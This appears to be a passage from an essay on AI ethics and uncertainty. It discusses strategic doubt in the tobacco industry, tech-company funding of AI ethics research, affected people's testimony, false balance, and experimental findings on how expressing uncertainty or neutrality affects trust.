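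### Doubt as a business strategy

Some organisations gain from other people's caution and try to prolong it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American tobacco companies did this. In 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. They promised to put people's health before every other business consideration. Privately, they had already accepted the conclusions of studies linking smoking to lung cancer.

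Tobacco companies also set up a research council. In 1986 it boasted that the industry had spent more than $130 million on independent research that had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. It also said that eminent scientists still considered questions about smoking and health unresolved. But lawyers, rather than scientists, usually decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The public learned the motive only when lawsuits uncovered it in 1998. Anyone who had waited for scientists to agree before taking a view on smoking had done what the companies wanted.

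Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies influence academic research on AI ethics in similar ways. They looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received grants or awards from such companies. The share rose to 97% when they also counted professors who had ever worked for these companies or received graduate funding from them. Of the 17 position papers on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had at least one author with a financial link to these companies. Leaked documents also showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

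These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unknown, so the true share with grants or awards could be as low as 39%. The 97% includes people whose only link was an internship. Of the 83 AI researchers with known funding, 48 had received grants or awards, which is again 58%. So the companies seem to have funded AI research in general, rather than singling out people who write about ethics. The figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions.

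Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several limits of their comparison. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from smoking. No lawsuit has exposed the companies' intentions, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the influence is deliberate. They also say they chose tobacco partly because it disgusts readers. That disgust may make readers more alert, but it isn't evidence that the two industries are alike.

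The tobacco companies spread doubt about whether their product was harmful, but most of the evidence about technology companies concerns which questions researchers ask. Abdalla and Abdalla complain, for example, that researchers treat fairness as a purely mathematical problem. A company could benefit more from a confident answer to that narrow problem than from doubt about fairness more broadly.

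In the more recent University College London survey, AI researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to want the stricter rule on training data. So researchers don't simply adopt their employers' interests, although it is easier to contradict an employer in a survey than in a published paper.

Several signs can help to tell honest uncertainty from strategic doubt:

- **Looking for the answer.** Honest doubters want someone to do the research that could settle the question. Most of the tobacco council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.
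- **One standard of proof.** A company that demands randomised trials before it accepts that its chatbot harms people should not cite happy customers as proof that it helps them.
- **Specific doubts.** Honest doubters can say which premise they doubt, how much, and what would change their minds. They don't ask for more when that evidence arrives.
- **Openness to interim measures.** Uncertainty about harm is rarely a reason to do nothing at all, so it is suspicious if someone's doubts always favour the same policy.
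- **The same view in private.** This is the most telling sign but the hardest to check, since outsiders seldom see internal documents.

A financial interest is a reason to look for these signs, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Google once dismissed a campaign group's criticisms because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, funded the group. The criticisms could still have been correct.

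### What the people affected know

Advice to study an issue before taking a stance is easier to follow for people with time, education and access to documents. The activists in Cerrillos had to find Google's water figure in a very long filing. If a court ignores a defendant's complaint about her risk score until she understands false positive rates, it will probably never hear the complaint. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. A demand for expertise can silence the same people even when it doesn't come from prejudice.

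Those people's experiences are also evidence, though they bear on some premises much more than others. The example in the table is a patient who used a therapy chatbot while she waited for a therapist.

| Premise | What her experience can show |
|---|---|
| The chatbot sometimes responds badly in a crisis | A great deal, since one reliable report is enough |
| Patients feel abandoned when a clinic gives them an app | That she felt this way, but not how many others do |
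| The chatbot relieves depression | Very little, since patients in the London trial improved about as much without the app |
| One serious harm outweighs thirty people helped | What the harm is like, but not how to weigh it against help for others |
| A clinic owes every patient a human therapist | What she missed, though other patients may not miss it |

A defendant can report that nobody explained her score or that she had no way to challenge it. But she can't tell from her own case whether the tool that scored her wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find that out.

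People affected by a technology also disagree with each other and have interests of their own. The patients who speak up may be those with the best or worst experiences, and patients who died can't report theirs. These are reasons to listen to many affected people, but they don't justify ignoring those who haven't read the literature.

Most of this is compatible with the argument for waiting. A patient who says that the chatbot ignored her when she mentioned suicide is reporting what happened, not answering the whole question, so she isn't trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. The clinic's manager needs to hear such reports to study the domain properly. Read this way, the advice to study first obliges experts to listen without requiring patients to keep quiet.

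Many people would add that residents are entitled to a say about their own water whether or not they know more than anyone else. But organisations can invite people to speak and still ignore them. Several technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Abdalla and Abdalla write that non-industry members concluded they had no power in it. The human rights organisation Access Now left because it did not find that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

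### Questions that need little study

Some questions about AI are easy. Suppose a student uses an AI tool to make a realistic sexual video of a classmate without her consent, then sends it to the whole school. Nobody needs to know how the tool works or have read any philosophy to be confident that this is wrong.

The verdict depends on only a few premises, such as that the video shows a real person, that she did not agree to it, and that sharing it humiliates her. If these three are independent, someone with a credence of 0.99 in each should have a credence of about 0.97 that all are true. The same calculation gave 0.33 for the five premises about risk scores, with a credence of 0.8 in each. The student also gives up nothing important by not sending the video, so he faces no difficult trade-off.

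The main moral theories also agree about this case. A consequentialist objects to the classmate's suffering, a Kantian to using her merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist to the cruelty. Someone who can't decide between these theories can still take a stance on the case. That stance is probably stable too, like people's answers to the easy kidney cases.

Politicians also agreed in 2025, when the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images of people without their consent. But the Act also requires websites to remove reported images within 48 hours, and civil liberties groups objected that this could lead sites to delete lawful material. So people can be nearly certain that an act is wrong and still be unsure how the law should deal with it. Small changes to the case can also make it harder to judge. If the student never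 showed the video to anyone, a consequentialist might find little harm in it, while others would still think he had wronged his classmate.

False balance means presenting two views as if they had similar support when they do not. Very few philosophers in the PhilPapers survey thought that any AI systems of 2020 were conscious. A radio programme that interviewed one philosopher from each side would correctly show that philosophers disagreed, but would misleadingly suggest an even split. Someone who calls every question about AI "complicated" makes the same mistake, even if she has no stake in the outcome.

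The opposite mistake is to treat a question as clear because one feels sure of the answer. Many people once felt sure that interracial marriage was wrong. Better tests are how many disputed premises the verdict depends on, and whether people with different moral theories and politics accept it for their own reasons.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

People may also hide their doubts because they expect to lose credibility. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the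 figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The table shows the combined effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty. An effect of −0.15 is a small drop, and −0.55 is a moderate one.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| As a sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

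People who learn that a number is uncertain should probably rely on it a little less, so the first column isn't necessarily bad news. The second column matters more to someone worried about her reputation, and giving a range had almost no effect on it. The result also held in the fourth experiment, on the contested subject of migration, where opponents and supporters of immigration responded to the stated uncertainty in much the same way.

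Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others as "an estimated 3.9%", with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

Later research mostly agrees. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people on Covid-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, as 23 of them had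 found individually. However, only seven studies were free of major methodological problems, and most used fictitious communicators.

The effect of expressing uncertainty seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), whereas reporting that scientists disagree had a small negative effect (−0.12). *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found no study in which reports of scientific disagreement had a positive effect. This is awkward for AI ethics, where disagreement among experts is one of the main reasons for doubt.

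In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose trust in a speaker who expressed doubt about evidence that fits what the audience already believes. If they are right, a critic of AI who admits that the evidence of harm is weak may lose the most trust among her own supporters.

Admitting uncertainty can limit the loss of trust if a claim turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which participants read a government representative's message about a Covid-19 vaccine and then learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the representative fell, but it fell less among people whose message had expressed uncertainty. However, uncertain messages may reach fewer people. *Expressions of uncertainty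 in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that science posts spread less when they expressed uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about moral claims

Those experiments concerned facts and numbers, and people may respond differently to doubt about right and wrong. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed that people think differently about relying on someone's word for a moral claim than for a factual one.

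Refusing to take a side on a moral question can backfire. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, ran 11 experiments with 4,383 people. In one, 301 participants read about a public figure who called an issue such as abortion "very complex" and said they could not take a side yet. Participants guessed that the speaker secretly held conservative views if the audience was liberal and liberal views if it was conservative. Guesses for the two audiences differed by 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the issue. Across the experiments, people sometimes trusted a speaker who openly disagreed with them more than one who stayed out of the argument.

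*Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes another 11 studies with similar results. In one, 600 people rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about more immigration. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them. The supplement to *Indifferent or Impartial?*, which appears to cover the same research, reports how participants rated people who posted about affirmative action on Facebook. On a seven-point scale, honesty ratings averaged 5.1 for posters who agreed with the participant, 4.6 for those who disagreed and 4.1 for those who were neutral. For trustworthiness, neutral posters and those who disagreed both scored about 3.9, compared with 4.4 for those who agreed, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

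The two teams explain the distrust differently. Silver and Shaw found that people distrusted neutral speakers only when their neutrality looked strategic, and not when they seemed to hold a genuine middle position. But in the affirmative action study, neutral posters still got lower moral ratings after the researchers controlled for what participants thought the posters privately believed. So suspicion of a hidden opinion can't be the whole explanation. Kelly reports that people also saw neutral speakers as apathetic and indecisive.

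Saying "I'm neutral" is also different from leaning one way and giving reasons for doubt. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, describes experiments closer to the second case. Participants read the opinion of someone who took a position on immigration, the death penalty or mask mandates, and who either acknowledged arguments for the other side or did not. The 618 participants generally liked the speaker less if she acknowledged those arguments. The drop was largest among people who shared her position and had few doubts themselves, and her opponents did not like her any better. In a pilot study, students had expected that acknowledging the other side would make them more popular.

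Other research is more encouraging. In *Unveiling the perception of politicians' intellectual humility*, 927 people generally preferred political leaders who showed intellectual humility. They liked openness to other views in leaders on both sides, but their reaction to a leader who admitted her own view might be wrong depended on whether they shared that view. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, studied relativism rather than uncertainty. They found that people thought better of someone who said both sides of a moral dispute can be right by their own standards than of someone who said at most one can be.

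How much a speaker seems to care may matter as much as how sure she is. Pacific Standard's *Political Passion Inspires Trust* reports that people see more integrity in someone who cares more about an issue, even if they disagree with her. The clinic's manager could tell her colleagues that the decision matters a great deal to her and that she leans towards offering the chatbot, with about 60% confidence. She could also tell them what would change her mind. This should seem less indifferent or evasive than saying "it's complicated", though none of these experiments seems to have tested a moral view stated as a number.
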